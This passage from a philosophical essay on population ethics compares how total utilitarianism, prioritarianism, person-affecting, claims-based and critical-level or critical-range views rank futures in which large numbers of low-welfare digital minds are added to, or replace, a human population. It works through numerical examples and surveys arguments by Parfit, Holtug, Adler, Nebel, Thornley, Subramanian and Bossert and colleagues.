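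Another reply is that nobody has reliable intuitions about totals of welfare, especially if the numbers come from a mathematical theory of choice between gambles. Francis answers that such doubt would equally undermine the idea that equal-sized benefits matter more for the worse off. His scale counts years of good life, so a level of 20 is as good as twenty years at a fixed good quality. He expects that many prioritarians would rather raise two people from 1 to 20 than one person from 20 to 100. Combined with Mere Addition, this preference implies that thirty billion people at 20 would be no worse than ten billion at 100, which he finds hard to believe.

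Parfit defended setting variable populations aside by comparing them with cases involving infinite happiness and suffering, which cause problems for many theories without discrediting them in finite cases. Francis accepts this reasoning when every theory has the same problem. But total utilitarianism avoids welfare diffusion, so he counts welfare diffusion against prioritarianism. He allows prioritarians several responses, including giving up transitivity, applying priority only to gains and losses for people who would exist anyway, or accepting welfare diffusion, which he does not think is clearly more implausible than some other positions in population ethics.

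Francis also describes a compromise that ranks populations of good lives by total welfare and gives priority to the worse off only below zero. Zero would be a less arbitrary cutoff for priority than most. In the standard case, where no life is bad, this view gives the same break-even points as total utilitarianism. It would protect humans more than full prioritarianism does, because it gives no priority to the worse off among lives worth living.

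### Bad lives

Prioritarians can point to better results where some lives are worse than nothing. The square root is undefined below zero, so these cases need another function, such as:

g(w) = 1 − exp(−w/50)

This function is strictly increasing and strictly concave, and it equals zero at zero welfare, so lives with positive welfare add to the score and lives with negative welfare subtract from it.

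The negative repugnant conclusion, which Holtug takes from the philosopher John Broome, is that a large enough population with lives slightly worse than nothing would be worse than ten billion people in extreme misery. Both total utilitarianism and prioritarianism imply it, but prioritarianism requires a larger population. One life at −100 is as bad as 100 lives at −1 under total utilitarianism, and as bad as about 316 under the prioritarian function above. Holtug suggests that people drawn to prioritarianism may well find this conclusion more disturbing than the positive one, because they care more about raising someone from −10 to −1 than from 1 to 10.

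Holtug also argues that prioritarianism gives a more plausible account of the asymmetry between good and bad lives. The strong version of the asymmetry holds that adding bad lives makes an outcome worse but adding good lives never makes it better. This implies that, other things being equal, it would be better if people had no more children, since some would have bad lives and the good lives of others could not compensate. Prioritarianism implies only what Holtug calls the weak asymmetry, that preventing a life at −l is better than creating one at l. Total utilitarianism treats the two as equally good.

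With the function above, a life at −l cancels out exp(l/50) lives at l. One life at −50 cancels out about 2.7 lives at 50, but one at −1 cancels out only about 1.02 lives at 1, so the weak asymmetry almost disappears for marginal minds. If a project created minds at either 1 or −1, total utilitarianism would favour it as long as fewer than half had bad lives, and this prioritarian function would favour it up to 49.5%. Any smooth function behaves this way near zero, because a small enough stretch of its curve is almost straight. A function with a sharp bend at zero, like Francis's compromise, would give bad lives noticeably more weight at every level.

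The asymmetry matters more if a project that aims for marginal lives sometimes produces terrible ones. Suppose most of the new minds have a welfare of 1 but the failures have a welfare of −50. Under total utilitarianism, the project makes the world worse if more than about 2% of the minds are failures. With the prioritarian function above, the limit is about 1.1%. Prioritarianism can therefore justify more caution than total utilitarianism about creating digital minds, but here the reason is the chance of severe suffering, not an objection to lives barely worth living.

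Holtug similarly argues that a much larger human population would probably have a lower standard of living, that some people would have welfare below zero, and that scarcity could cause violence and war. How far this applies to digital minds depends on how they are built and how their resources are shared.

Holtug's last argument concerns repugnant conclusions at higher levels of welfare. If everyone in both populations gains the same amount of welfare, so that the smaller population has ecstatic lives and the larger one excellent lives, it seems much less disturbing that the larger one could be better. Holtug suggests that this is partly because the worse off are now doing well, and that prioritarianism explains it by giving extra weight to their gains.

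The numbers give this argument only limited support. With humans at welfare level 100 and digital minds at 1, one human counts for as much as 100 minds under total utilitarianism, and 10 under a prioritarian view that takes the square root of welfare. If everyone is 100 units better off, the figures fall to about 2 and 1.4. Total utilitarianism therefore also treats the two cases differently, and by this measure the difference is larger. If a repugnant conclusion is less disturbing when the worse off are doing well, it should be most disturbing when they are at level 1, where far fewer of them are needed to match one human under prioritarianism than under total utilitarianism.

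### Capping what one life can contribute

The function 1 − exp(−w/50) also never reaches 1. More welfare always makes a life count for more, but no life can count for more than a fixed maximum. Prioritarianism with such a ceiling is called asymptotic prioritarianism. It is a response to the monstrous conclusion, the claim that for any population there is a better one consisting of a single extremely happy individual.

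Total utilitarianism implies the monstrous conclusion, since it ranks one digital mind with 100,001 units of welfare above the thousand humans in Keep. Ordinary prioritarianism can greatly raise the welfare this mind would need without ruling out the conclusion. The mind would need more than 100 million units with the square root, and a number of units more than 2,000 digits long with the logarithm. With the ceiling, no amount is enough. The thousand humans score about 865, and it would take at least 865 digital minds to match them, however happy each one was. This would limit the claims of the extremely happy minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe.

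A drawback of the ceiling is that once someone is close enough to it, no further gain for them, however large, can outweigh a small fixed gain for someone worse off. With this function, raising one human's welfare from 64 to 64.01 is better than giving any amount of extra welfare to a mind already at 500. Prioritarians already accept that a small benefit to the worse off can outweigh a very large one to the better off, so some may accept this implication too.

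A ceiling gives no such protection against marginal minds, because it limits how much each life contributes, not how many lives there are. In the standard case, this function has break-even points of about 7,207 for Shift and 43,667 for Replace. These are higher than with the square root, but only because the function is less steep near zero. The ceiling itself favours marginal minds, since a mind at level 1 scores about 0.0198, so 51 of them outrank any single life, however good. Under total utilitarianism, the number of marginal minds needed to replace the thousand humans grows without limit as the humans get happier, whereas under asymptotic prioritarianism with this function, 50,502 would always be enough.

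## Giving priority only to those who exist whatever we choose

Prioritarians can reply that their view is about how to divide benefits among a given set of people, so it gives no reason to create more people. Parfit took this position in 2012 when responding to the suggestion that we have prioritarian reasons to have children because possible people would be badly off if they never existed. He answered that people who never exist are not among the badly off, and that choices affecting who exists call for other principles.

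This restriction goes further than his earlier "quarantining" of different-sized populations, and taken literally it rules out too much. Suppose Nagel's choice between the city and the suburb would affect which grandchildren he later has. The two outcomes then contain different people, so prioritarianism would no longer apply to his two children. Most large decisions affect who is born later, so a prioritarian who wants to assess them has to apply priority weighting to only some of the people involved.

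The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Otsuka (2022) and Shlomi Segall (2022) as critics of Parfit's restriction. One difficulty is finding a reason for it that fits the rest of his view. He held that the weight of a benefit depends only on how badly off the recipient is, and Nagel's second child is just as badly off whether or not some grandchild exists in only one of the outcomes. A possible reason for ignoring extra people is the narrow person-affecting principle that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone. But Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, points out that Parfit called this principle "deeply mistaken" in his last published work. Another option is to give priority only to gains and losses that leave people better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. Francis notes Otsuka's suggestion that Parfit would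 have endorsed something similar. But the weight of a benefit would then depend on more than the recipient's level of welfare.

### Counting only people who exist in both outcomes

The simplest restricted view ignores everyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes being compared. Relative to that comparison, Holtug calls people who exist in both outcomes "necessary" and people who exist in only one "contingent".

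In the standard case, the humans are necessary when we compare Keep with Add or Shift, and the digital minds are contingent. Keep and Add are equally good, because every human is at 100 in both. Keep is better than Shift however many digital minds Shift contains, because each human loses 36 units in Shift and the digital minds' welfare doesn't count. With the square root, Keep scores 10,000 and Shift scores 8,000. This view protects humans much more strongly than total utilitarianism or ordinary prioritarianism does.

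The protection does not extend to Replace, in which the thousand humans never exist. Nobody exists in both Keep and Replace, so the view either treats the two outcomes as equally good or does not compare them. Either way, it does not rank a future with a thousand humans at 100 above one with a single digital mind at 1. The view therefore protects people who will exist anyway, such as everyone alive today, but gives no reason to want later generations of humans to exist.

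A related difficulty is the non-identity problem, which arises when a choice affects both who will exist and how well they will live. Adler describes two outcomes with the same number of people. Anyone who exists in both is as well off in one as in the other. The first outcome also contains people with wonderful lives, and the second instead contains different people with terrible lives. If existing is neither better nor worse for someone than never existing, the narrow person-affecting principle implies that neither outcome is better.

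For example, a company might choose between a design that produces a million digital minds at welfare level 100 and one that produces a million different minds at level 1, with the same effects on humans. The minds at level 1 could not have had better lives, because they would not exist under the other design. If only necessary people count, the company has no reason to prefer the better design. Such cases could be common if a new architecture or training run produces a different mind rather than an improved version of the same one.

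The view also gives no weight to the suffering of minds that exist only if we create them. If the digital minds in Add were at −50, Add would still be as good as Keep. If their work raised every human from 100 to 101, Add would be better than Keep, however many minds were suffering. One remedy is the strong asymmetry, which counts contingent people only if their lives are bad, but then no number of good new lives could make up for a single bad one.

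Even if every life is good, the ranking can be inconsistent. Suppose we can create no digital minds, create some at welfare level 1, or create the same ones at level 50. Creating them at either level is as good as creating none, because in both comparisons their existence depends on our choice. But creating them at 50 is better than creating them at 1, because the same minds exist in both outcomes.

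We could avoid this by counting only people who exist in every available outcome. The minds would count for nothing as long as we could choose not to create them, so it wouldn't matter whether we created them with a welfare level of 1 or 50. If we could no longer choose to create none, it would matter a great deal. Roberts (2020), in *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, considers two objections to the idea that whether one outcome is worse than another can depend on whether a third is available.

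### Counting only actual people

Another restriction is to count everyone who actually exists at some point and ignore people who never exist. Suppose that n is 5,000 and we use the square root. If we choose Keep, the digital minds never exist, so only the humans count and Keep beats Shift by 10,000 to 8,000. If we choose Shift, the digital minds exist, so they count too and Shift beats Keep by 13,000 to 10,000. Whichever option we choose turns out better, so the ranking can't help us decide.

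The same thing happens when we compare Keep with Replace. If we choose Keep, Keep ranks higher, by 10,000 to zero. If we choose Replace, Replace ranks higher even if it creates only one digital mind, because the thousand humans never exist and so don't count.

This version handles suffering somewhat better. If we create minds with bad lives, those minds are actual and their suffering makes the outcome worse, whereas if we don't create them, nobody actual has lost anything. But if their work would have benefited humans, there is again no stable answer. If we don't create them, we would have to say that creating them would have been better, but if we create enough of them, we would have to say that it was worse.

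### Pluralist prioritarianism

We could count contingent people without giving them priority, instead of ignoring them. Holtug considers a view he calls pluralist prioritarianism, which applies prioritarianism to necessary people and a different principle, such as total utilitarianism, to contingent people. Everyone is contingent when we compare Keep with Replace, so Replace is better only if it contains more than 100,000 digital minds. The view therefore avoids the super-repugnant conclusion in this comparison, but not the ordinary repugnant conclusion.

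In Shift, we need to compare the humans' weighted welfare with the digital minds' unweighted welfare. If we add the two, each human's loss counts as 2 and each new mind counts as 1, so Shift is better than Keep when there are more than 2,000 minds, as under ordinary prioritarianism. Multiplying the square root by 20 would leave comparisons among necessary people unchanged, but each human's loss would count as 40. Shift would then be better only with more than 40,000 minds, compared with 36,000 under total utilitarianism. How much protection humans get therefore depends on the multiplier, and the idea of giving priority to the worse off does not settle which multiplier to use.

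Holtug rejects pluralist prioritarianism because it makes "better than" intransitive. His argument uses three outcomes and groups of people, but one human and two possible digital minds, Q and R, are enough to show how it works. The welfare levels below are illustrative.

| Outcome | Human | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | does not exist |
| B | 64 | 16 | does not exist |
| C | 64 | does not exist | 16 |

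Suppose we value a necessary person's welfare at 20 times its square root. The human and Q exist in both A and B, so we apply priority to both. A scores 20 × (10 + 1) = 220 and B scores 20 × (8 + 4) = 240, so B is better, although its total welfare is only 80, compared with 101 in A.

B and C are equally good. The human is at 64 in both, and the contingent minds contribute 16 units each.

When we compare A with C, only the human is necessary. The human contributes 200 in A and 160 in C. Adding Q's 1 unit in A and R's 16 in C gives totals of 201 and 176, so A is better than C. But if B is better than A, and C is as good as B, then by transitivity C must be better than A.

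The inconsistency arises because having a digital mind with welfare 16 instead of 1 adds 60 to an outcome's value if the same mind exists in both outcomes, but only 15 if the minds are different. Holtug notes that replacing total utilitarianism with another principle for contingent people would not remove this feature. Changing the multiplier would not solve the problem either, because with the ordinary square root the same inconsistency appears if we divide every welfare level in the table by 400.

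Francis mentions that intransitive views may be vulnerable to value pumps, in which a series of apparently acceptable trades leaves someone worse off. In this example, someone who starts with C could pay a little to get A, pay again to get B, and then exchange B for C at no cost, ending up where they started but having paid twice.

### Claims and the benefit of existing

Claims-based views start from what each person would gain or lose. In Adler's "claims-across-outcomes" model, someone has a claim to one outcome over another if she is better off in the first. If at least one person has a claim to an outcome and nobody has a claim against it, that outcome is better. If two people's claims conflict and nobody else is affected, the outcome with the stronger claim is better.

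The strength of a person's claim can depend on both how much she would gain and how well off she would otherwise be. Adler thinks it plausible that if two people would gain the same amount, the worse-off person has the stronger claim. This supports transferring welfare from the better off to the worse off, but it doesn't by itself imply the prioritarian formula, because it is also compatible with a rule that always gives precedence to the worst-off person.

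Whether a possible digital mind has a claim to exist depends on whether existing can be better for it than never existing. A common objection is that never existing would then be worse for it, but if it never existed, there would be nobody for whom that could be worse. Holtug and Adler think the comparison still makes sense. Francis describes an intermediate position, which he traces to Parfit and the philosopher Jeff McMahan, on which creating someone with a good life can benefit her without making her better off than she would have been.

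If existence and non-existence are not comparable, only the humans have claims in the choice between Keep and Shift, so Keep is better whatever n is. Keep and Add are neither better nor worse than each other, and nobody has a claim in Replace. These verdicts and their drawbacks are much the same as when only necessary people count. Adler considers this version problematic and prefers the one on which existence and non-existence are comparable.

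On Adler's preferred version, each digital mind has a claim to exist. If we treat never existing as equivalent to level zero and measure claims with the square root, each human's claim against Shift is 2 and each mind's claim in favour is 1. The total claims on each side are again equal at 2,000 minds. Adler accepts that his version implies the repugnant conclusion, provided that welfare is fully comparable and measurable. But it avoids the non-identity problem, because it ranks populations of the same size without regard to who is in them.

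So thinking in terms of claims does not by itself protect humans from being outweighed by large numbers of marginal minds. The protection comes from denying that existence can be better for someone than non-existence, which also creates the non-identity problem. Adler's ranking covers only the interests of persons, though he says other sentient beings matter too. It might therefore include sophisticated digital minds but leave out tiny insect-like ones, whose interests would need separate treatment.

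### Complaints against a choice

Francis thinks intransitivity is less troubling in a view about what we ought to do than in a view about which outcomes are better. In *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, Nebel (2017) proposes a view of the first kind, which he calls person-affecting prioritarianism.

In a version of one of Nebel's examples, either Ann or Bob will exist, with equal probability. A safe option gives whoever exists a welfare level of 49. A risky option gives Ann 0 if she exists and Bob 100 if he does. The risky option has higher expected welfare, 50 instead of 49. But if Ann exists, we can't justify the gamble to her by saying it was in her interests, since the good result would have gone to Bob.

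If Ann were certain to exist and could end up at either 0 or 100, we could give her that justification. A prioritarian who maximises the expected sum of square roots prefers the safe option in both cases, by 7 to 5, and so misses the difference between them.

According to Nebel, someone has a complaint if an alternative would have been better for her and our choice did not maximise her expected welfare, conditional on her existence. Her complaint is stronger the more she loses and the worse off she is. On this view, we ought to choose the option with the weakest complaints, discounted by their probability. If nobody would have a complaint, we should choose the impartially best option.

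Every human could complain about Shift, but nobody could complain about Keep, because minds that never exist have no complaints. We should therefore choose Keep over Shift however many minds Shift contains. Nobody has a complaint when the choice is between Keep and Add, or between Keep and Replace, so we should follow the impartial ranking. Nebel allows different impartial rankings. If we use total utilitarianism, we should choose Add over Keep, and Replace over Keep once Replace contains more than 100,000 minds. Complaints then do not prevent the repugnant conclusion when we compare Keep with Replace.

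The impartial ranking also helps with the non-identity problem. If a company can create a million minds at welfare level 100 or a different million at level 1, and humans are unaffected, it should choose the first design. But if the first design made one human 0.01 units worse off, she would have the only complaint, and the rule as stated would favour the second. Nebel allows for a variant in which the overall good can sometimes outweigh complaints.

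He also suggests that people might have a complaint if someone creates them with lives not worth living. Some such addition seems necessary for digital minds. Otherwise, if humans would benefit from the work of minds that suffer, the only complaints would be those of humans against not creating those minds.

### When the digital minds exist whatever we choose

Restricted views protect humans from being outweighed by digital minds that might never exist. Once the minds exist, they receive full priority in later choices about how to treat them, because they are then necessary people. Suppose we have chosen Add with 2,100 digital minds and can now lower every human from 100 to 64 and raise every mind from 1 to 4. With the square root, the score rises from 12,100 to 12,200, although total welfare falls from 102,100 to 72,400. The transfer is therefore an improvement even if only necessary people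 count.

This is awkward for anyone who begins by comparing Keep with Add. She has no objection to creating the minds, because the two outcomes are equally good. She then has a reason to make the transfer. But she thinks the final outcome is worse than Keep, since only the humans exist in both and each is 36 units worse off. She could avoid this by refusing to create the minds, but she would be refusing because of what she predicts about later choices, since nothing about Add itself makes it worse than Keep.

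Whether the minds are necessary also depends on who is choosing. If all developers could agree not to create them, the minds would be contingent from the developers' point of view. But a government that couldn't stop developers from creating them would have to treat them as necessary, provided the same minds would exist whatever it did.

But if companies replace digital minds frequently, a new law could easily change which ones they create. Suppose a law would raise the welfare of all future digital minds from 1 to 50 but also lead companies to build different minds. Billions of minds might exist with or without the law, but none would exist in both outcomes. If only necessary people count, the improvement in the minds' lives would give the government no reason to pass the law.

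## Critical levels: when an extra life must be more than barely worth living

Critical-level views count everyone who ever exists, regardless of who they are. They therefore favour the law in the last example, because a billion minds at level 50 are better than a billion different minds at level 1. They also count against creating minds at level 1 at all if the critical level, above which an extra life improves an outcome, is higher than 1.

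According to Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed critical-level utilitarianism in 1984 as a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion. We subtract the critical level c from each welfare level before adding:

(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₘ − c)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a prioritarian version from a 2009 paper by Adler, which first passes both the welfare level and the critical level through the weighting function:

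[g(w₁) − g(c)] + [g(w₂) − g(c)] + … + [g(wₘ) − g(c)]

The critical level c affects comparisons only between populations of different sizes. Suppose c is 25 and g is the square root. A human at 100 then adds 75 to the utilitarian score and 5 to the prioritarian score, while a digital mind at 1 adds −24 and −4, respectively.

| Outcome | Critical-level utilitarian score | Critical-level prioritarian score |
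|---|---|---|
| Keep | 75,000 | 5,000 |
| Add | 75,000 − 24n | 5,000 − 4n |
| Shift | 39,000 − 24n | 3,000 − 4n |
| Replace | −24N | −4N |

Keep is better than each of the other three, however many minds they contain. This verdict is much clearer than the one we get by counting only necessary people. Any value of c between 1 and 100 gives the same ranking. But if c were only 0.5, each mind would add 0.5 to the utilitarian score, and Shift would beat Keep once it contained more than 72,000 of them.

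A critical level also changes the best way to spend a fixed budget. Suppose again that a mind costing k units of resources has a welfare level of kᵃ, with a less than 1, so that total utilitarianism favours ever smaller minds. With a critical level, a budget of B units scores:

(B/k) × (kᵃ − c)

This is highest when each mind's welfare is c/(1 − a). If c is 25 and a is ½, the best welfare level is 50, or about 44 with the square root. Smaller minds still produce more welfare per unit of resources, but 25 is now subtracted from the score for each mind, so below a certain size it is better to make fewer, larger minds.

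Similarly, it becomes better to run a mind for longer than to keep replacing it. If a mind gains welfare at the same rate as a human who reaches 100 over 80 years, it needs 20 years of experience to reach 25. At a thousand times human speed, that takes just over a week. If a company deleted such a mind every evening and started another, each one would make the world worse, but a mind that ran for eight days would make it slightly better.

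### Replacement just above the level

On this view, no number of marginal minds can outweigh the humans, but enough minds just above the critical level can. A mind at 26 adds 1 to the utilitarian score, so Replace is better than Keep once it contains more than 75,000 such minds. On the prioritarian version, each adds about 0.099, so the break-even point is about 50,495 minds.

| Welfare of each mind | Total utilitarianism | Square-root prioritarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism | Critical-level prioritarianism |
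|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 3,846 | 1,961 | 75,000 | 50,495 |
| 36 | 2,778 | 1,667 | 6,818 | 5,000 |
| 64 | 1,563 | 1,250 | 1,923 | 1,667 |

The table shows roughly how many minds it takes for Replace to match Keep. The critical level changes this number a lot when the minds' welfare barely exceeds that level, and only a little when they live nearly as well as the humans.

The philosopher John Broome calls the result for minds at 26 the critical-level repugnant conclusion. *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* (Subramanian 2023) quotes a 1997 reply by Blackorby, Donaldson and Walter Bossert. They do not find the conclusion unattractive if the critical level is reasonable. Following Amartya Sen, they would set it high enough that having more people above it is clearly an improvement. They also cite James Griffin, who looks for lives with the "capacity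 to appreciate beauty, to form deep loving relationships" and to accomplish something beyond staying alive.

If every life above 25 meets Griffin's description, Replace is a world of 75,001 decent lives instead of 1,000 excellent ones, with almost twenty times as much welfare. That is much easier to accept than a world of muzak and potatoes, and it avoids the part of Parfit's complaint about the best things in life disappearing. Anyone who wants humans in particular to exist will still object, but the formula gives no weight to whether a life is human.

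For digital minds, however, Griffin's description may not pick out a single welfare level. It concerns what a being can do, while the formula uses the welfare of a whole life. A mind that loved music and had close friends could have a lifetime welfare of only 1 if somebody deleted it after a few hours, and a simple mind with slight pleasures could reach 26 by running for long enough.

The prioritarian version has another problem above the critical level. If c is 25 and welfare is transformed by taking its square root, 3,001 minds at 100 rank above 1,000 humans at 400, although they have about a quarter less total welfare. This is the welfare diffusion that Francis expected to reappear at higher levels.

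### The sadistic conclusion

On this view, adding a mind at level 1 makes an outcome worse, so adding enough of them is worse than adding one mind in agony. With c at 25, adding one mind at −100 changes the utilitarian score by −125, while adding six minds at 1 changes it by −144. Adding one terrible life is therefore better than adding six lives worth living, which is an instance of the sadistic conclusion.

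Subramanian's paper states the general condition. Adding p minds at −a is better than adding q minds at a positive level b below c if:

q > p × (a + c)/(c − b)

In the example, (a + c)/(c − b) is 125/24, or about 5.2. This ratio is alarming at the scale forecasters expect for digital minds. If a company had to choose between creating a billion minds at level 1 and 190 million at −100, creating the 190 million would be better on the critical-level view.

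Giving priority to the worse off makes this less extreme but does not remove it. With the function 1 − exp(−w/50), adding one mind at −100 is better only when the alternative is adding at least 19 minds at level 1. Thornley makes the general point in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*: if the critical level is above the level at which a life is neutral for its subject, then every population of awful lives is better than some population made up entirely of good lives.

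Subramanian does not think this is a serious objection. On this view, creating neither group is better than creating either, so it does not imply that we should create tormented minds. It implies only that one bad addition is less bad than the other. He adds that anyone who finds the repugnant conclusion repugnant already thinks there is something wrong with adding lives that are barely worth living, and should not be surprised if adding a great many of them is very bad. He quotes a similar defence by Armstrong, who compares creating a large, permanent underclass whose limited lives are just worth living to creating a single victim whose life falls slightly below that line. It does not seem outrageous to prefer creating the single victim.

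This defence is most convincing when the victim's life is only slightly bad. The sadistic conclusion also holds for victims in extreme agony, so defenders must also say that adding enough mildly pleasant lives is worse than adding lives of torture. Armstrong's example may also get some of its force from inequality, because an underclass lives alongside people who are much better off. A population made up only of simple minds enjoying slight pleasures is not an underclass, and its members may be doing as well as minds of their kind can. Critical-level views still treat adding these minds as just as bad as adding an underclass with the same welfare.

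### Tiny differences and single lives

Thornley also objects to how much depends on the exact critical level. On any view with a single critical level, including total utilitarianism, two lives can fall on opposite sides of that level even if they differ only by the pain of a couple of hangnails. Yet enough lives just above the level would be better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough lives just below it would be worse than any population of awful lives.

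For example, more than 7.5 million minds at 25.01 rank above the thousand humans in Keep, and more than 12.5 million minds at 24.99 rank below a thousand humans at −100. Moving the critical level does not help, because it seems wrong for lives just above a low level to replace wonderful ones, or for lives just below a high level to count as worse than a population in misery.

It also follows that a single mind at 25.01 is better than any number at 24.99. Thornley finds this especially implausible for long, turbulent lives, in which one more hangnail should hardly matter among all the joys and miseries. Total utilitarianism draws an equally sharp line at zero, so this is not a reason to prefer it. But zero separates lives that are good for their subjects from lives that are bad for them, while nothing changes for a mind when its welfare rises past 25.

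Subramanian considers two other problems more serious than the sadistic conclusion. One is what he calls the "despotism of the best-off", where adding a single person with an enormously high level of welfare can be better than adding ten billion people with comfortable lives. This is close to the monstrous conclusion, and a positive critical level makes it somewhat worse than it is under total utilitarianism. With c at 25, one digital mind needs just over 75,025 units of welfare to outrank the thousand humans in Keep, instead of just over 100,000, because 25 is subtracted for each of the thousand humans but only once for the single mind. For the same reason, the figure with the square root drops from 100 million to about 25 million. A critical level thus makes it harder to justify replacing humans with many minds whose lives are barely worth living, but easier to justify replacing them with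 a few extremely happy ones.

His other problem, the "despotism of the worst-off", arises when we try to avoid the first. Subramanian suggests that if everyone is above the critical level, the larger population should always be better. He shows that, with a standard family of weighting functions, critical-level prioritarianism agrees with this only in the limit, as priority for the worse off becomes absolute. We would then judge each addition solely by its worst-off member. Adding one person could therefore be better than adding many if that person were slightly better off than the worst-off of the many, even if all the others had excellent lives.

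This objection is weaker than the first because prioritarians don't have to accept the principle that leads to it. Under that principle, 1,001 minds at welfare level 26 would be better than 1,000 humans at level 100. Ordinary critical-level prioritarianism requires about fifty times as many minds, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to protect the humans.

### Choosing the level

A critical level must be above the welfare of marginal minds to rule out creating them, but the same level also applies to humans. With c at 25, a child whose life will be at 20 makes the world worse by being born, even if the child is glad to be alive and nobody else is affected. If we raised c to 70 to exclude more digital minds, every human in Shift would count against the outcome too.

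A critical level above the welfare of all ordinary human lives has stranger results. If c were 110, each human in Keep would contribute −10, and Keep would score −10,000. An empty world would be better, and so would Replace with up to 91 minds at level 1, since 91 × −109 is −9,919. Keep would rank below Replace because it contains more lives, each of which lowers the total. One response is to use different critical levels for humans and digital minds, but that needs its own justification.

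Subramanian suggests setting the critical level by compromise. He thinks people who worry about both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions have two levels in mind: a lower one, above which a life is more than barely worth living, and a higher one, above which it is decent. Accepting a life below the higher level causes one kind of regret, and rejecting a life above the lower level causes another. If each kind grows with the square of the distance from the relevant level, a single critical level minimizes their sum. When both kinds grow equally fast, this critical level is halfway between the two levels, so levels of 5 and 45 would give a critical level of 25.

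This shows how someone could arrive at a figure, though the result depends on where the two levels are and how much weight each kind of regret gets. It doesn't remove the sadistic conclusion. Subramanian accepts that adding people whose lives fall below the chosen level can be worse than adding fewer people with bad lives. Some sufficientarians set their critical level separately from the threshold at which someone has enough, though that threshold might seem another natural choice.

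### Critical ranges

Broome argued in 1992 that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify. Blackorby and Donaldson replied by suggesting an interval of levels instead. An interval also fits what Broome later called the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person is very often neither good nor bad in itself, and not just at one exact level of welfare.

On a critical-range view, we calculate each outcome's critical-level score for every value of c in the range. One outcome is better than another if its score is higher for every value of c. If the ranking changes with c, the two outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

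Suppose the range runs from 0 to 25. At c = 0, the view agrees with total utilitarianism, so Add is better than Keep by n. At c = 25, Keep is better by 24n. Add and Keep are therefore incomparable for any n. Keep is better than Shift at every value of c in the range if n is below 36,000. Above that, Shift is better at c = 0 and Keep is better at c = 25, so they are incomparable too. Keep and Replace become incomparable when N exceeds 100,000.

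These are the break-even points of total utilitarianism, but now Shift and Replace only stop being worse than Keep when they pass them, and never become better. If we use the square root, this happens much sooner, at 2,000 minds for Shift and 10,000 for Replace.

Unlike a tie, incomparability can persist when one option gets slightly better. Shift with 40,000 minds is incomparable with Keep, and would remain so if every human's welfare in Keep rose from 100 to 101. Whether incomparability protects the humans depends on what we may do when neither option is better. If we may choose either, then as far as the ranking goes, a company that wanted to create the minds would do nothing wrong by choosing Shift.

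Bossert and colleagues show in *The structure of critical sets* that, under very mild assumptions, the neutral levels form an unbroken range if there are at least two of them. Suppose that adding a life at 5 or at 20 would leave the new outcome incomparable with the old. If adding a life at 10 made things better, adding one at 20 would too, because raising that life's welfare cannot make the outcome worse. Likewise, if adding a life at 10 made things worse, so would adding one at 5. A life at 10 must therefore also be neutral. They add that the range must have limits if some lives are good enough to improve any outcome and others bad enough to worsen it.

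Bossert and colleagues mainly aim to separate two rules that earlier writers often treated as the same. Critical-range utilitarianism requires the better outcome to be ahead at every value in the range, while critical-band utilitarianism requires it only to be at least level at every value. The rules disagree only at the ends of the range, and only if the range includes its endpoints. For example, when Shift contains exactly 36,000 minds, it ties with Keep at c = 0 and is behind at every higher value. Keep is therefore better on the band rule and incomparable with Shift on the range rule. The distinction matters for proofs but would rarely affect a real choice. Bossert and colleagues also say that their results carry over to prioritarian versions.

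### Neutral lives that cancel gains

Adding lives in the range is neutral, but it can prevent a simultaneous improvement from making the outcome better overall. Suppose we raise a thousand humans from 64 to 100 and also add some digital minds at level 1. The first change is clearly an improvement and the second is neutral, but together they are not an improvement if there are more than 1,500 minds. At c = 25, the humans gain 36,000 in total and each mind subtracts 24, so 1,501 minds outweigh the gain. At c = 0, the combined change is still positive, so the outcomes are incomparable.

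Broome described such lives as swallowing up goodness and badness, and enough of them can swallow any finite amount. A thousand humans at 100 together with 8,334 minds at level 1 are no better than a thousand humans at −100. Likewise, lowering every human in Keep from 100 to −100 does not make the outcome worse if the same change adds more than 200,000 minds at level 1. So if the critical range includes zero, even extreme human suffering may not count against a large enough project to create marginal minds.

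Thornley and Broome both find this worrying, but Thornley notes that Wlodek Rabinowicz, Johan Frick and Johan Gustafsson accept it. He then tries to make it harder to accept. A life might contain only a minute of dreamless sleep, with nothing good or bad in it, or only dreamless sleep and a second of happiness. Wherever the critical range lies, some lives that contain only good and neutral things can cancel out goodness, or some that contain only bad and neutral things can cancel out badness. If the range runs from 0 to 25, a digital mind that felt one unit of mild pleasure and no pain could cancel out goodness. It seems odd that creating beings who feel only pleasure could stop an enormous benefit to humans from being an improvement.

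Critical ranges soften the sharp line between lives at 24.99 and 25.01. It is no longer true that a single mind at 25.01 is better than any number at 24.99, but it is still not worse than any number of them. Thornley objects to this too when the lives contain only happiness. If designers built minds that couldn't feel pain, a trillion of them could never be better than one with slightly more pleasure than each of them has, even though their total pleasure would be vastly greater.

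### Thresholds that grow with the difference in numbers

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) take a more general approach in *Population ethics with thresholds*. They use one critical level, α, but count one outcome as at least as good as another only if it leads by at least h(k), where k is the difference in population size. The required lead is zero when the populations are the same size, so such outcomes are always comparable. If neither outcome has the required lead, they are incomparable. The rationale is that populations of different sizes are difficult to compare, because some people in one have no counterparts in the other.

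The required lead can be proportional to k, so that h(k) = βk. Bossert and colleagues prove that this gives the same ranking as a critical band from α − β to α + β. A band from 0 to 25 corresponds to α = 12.5 and β = 12.5. In the choice between Keep and Shift, Keep leads by 36,000 + 11.5n and the required lead is 12.5n, so Keep's lead is large enough as long as n is at most 36,000.

They also identify which of these rankings avoid the two best-known problems. The repugnant conclusion does not follow if α is above zero. The sadistic conclusion does not follow if h(k) is at least k times the absolute value of α for every k. The band from 0 to 25 meets both conditions, the second with equality. A band from 5 to 25 would fail the second, because adding a mind at level 1 would make things worse, and adding enough such minds would be worse than adding one in agony.

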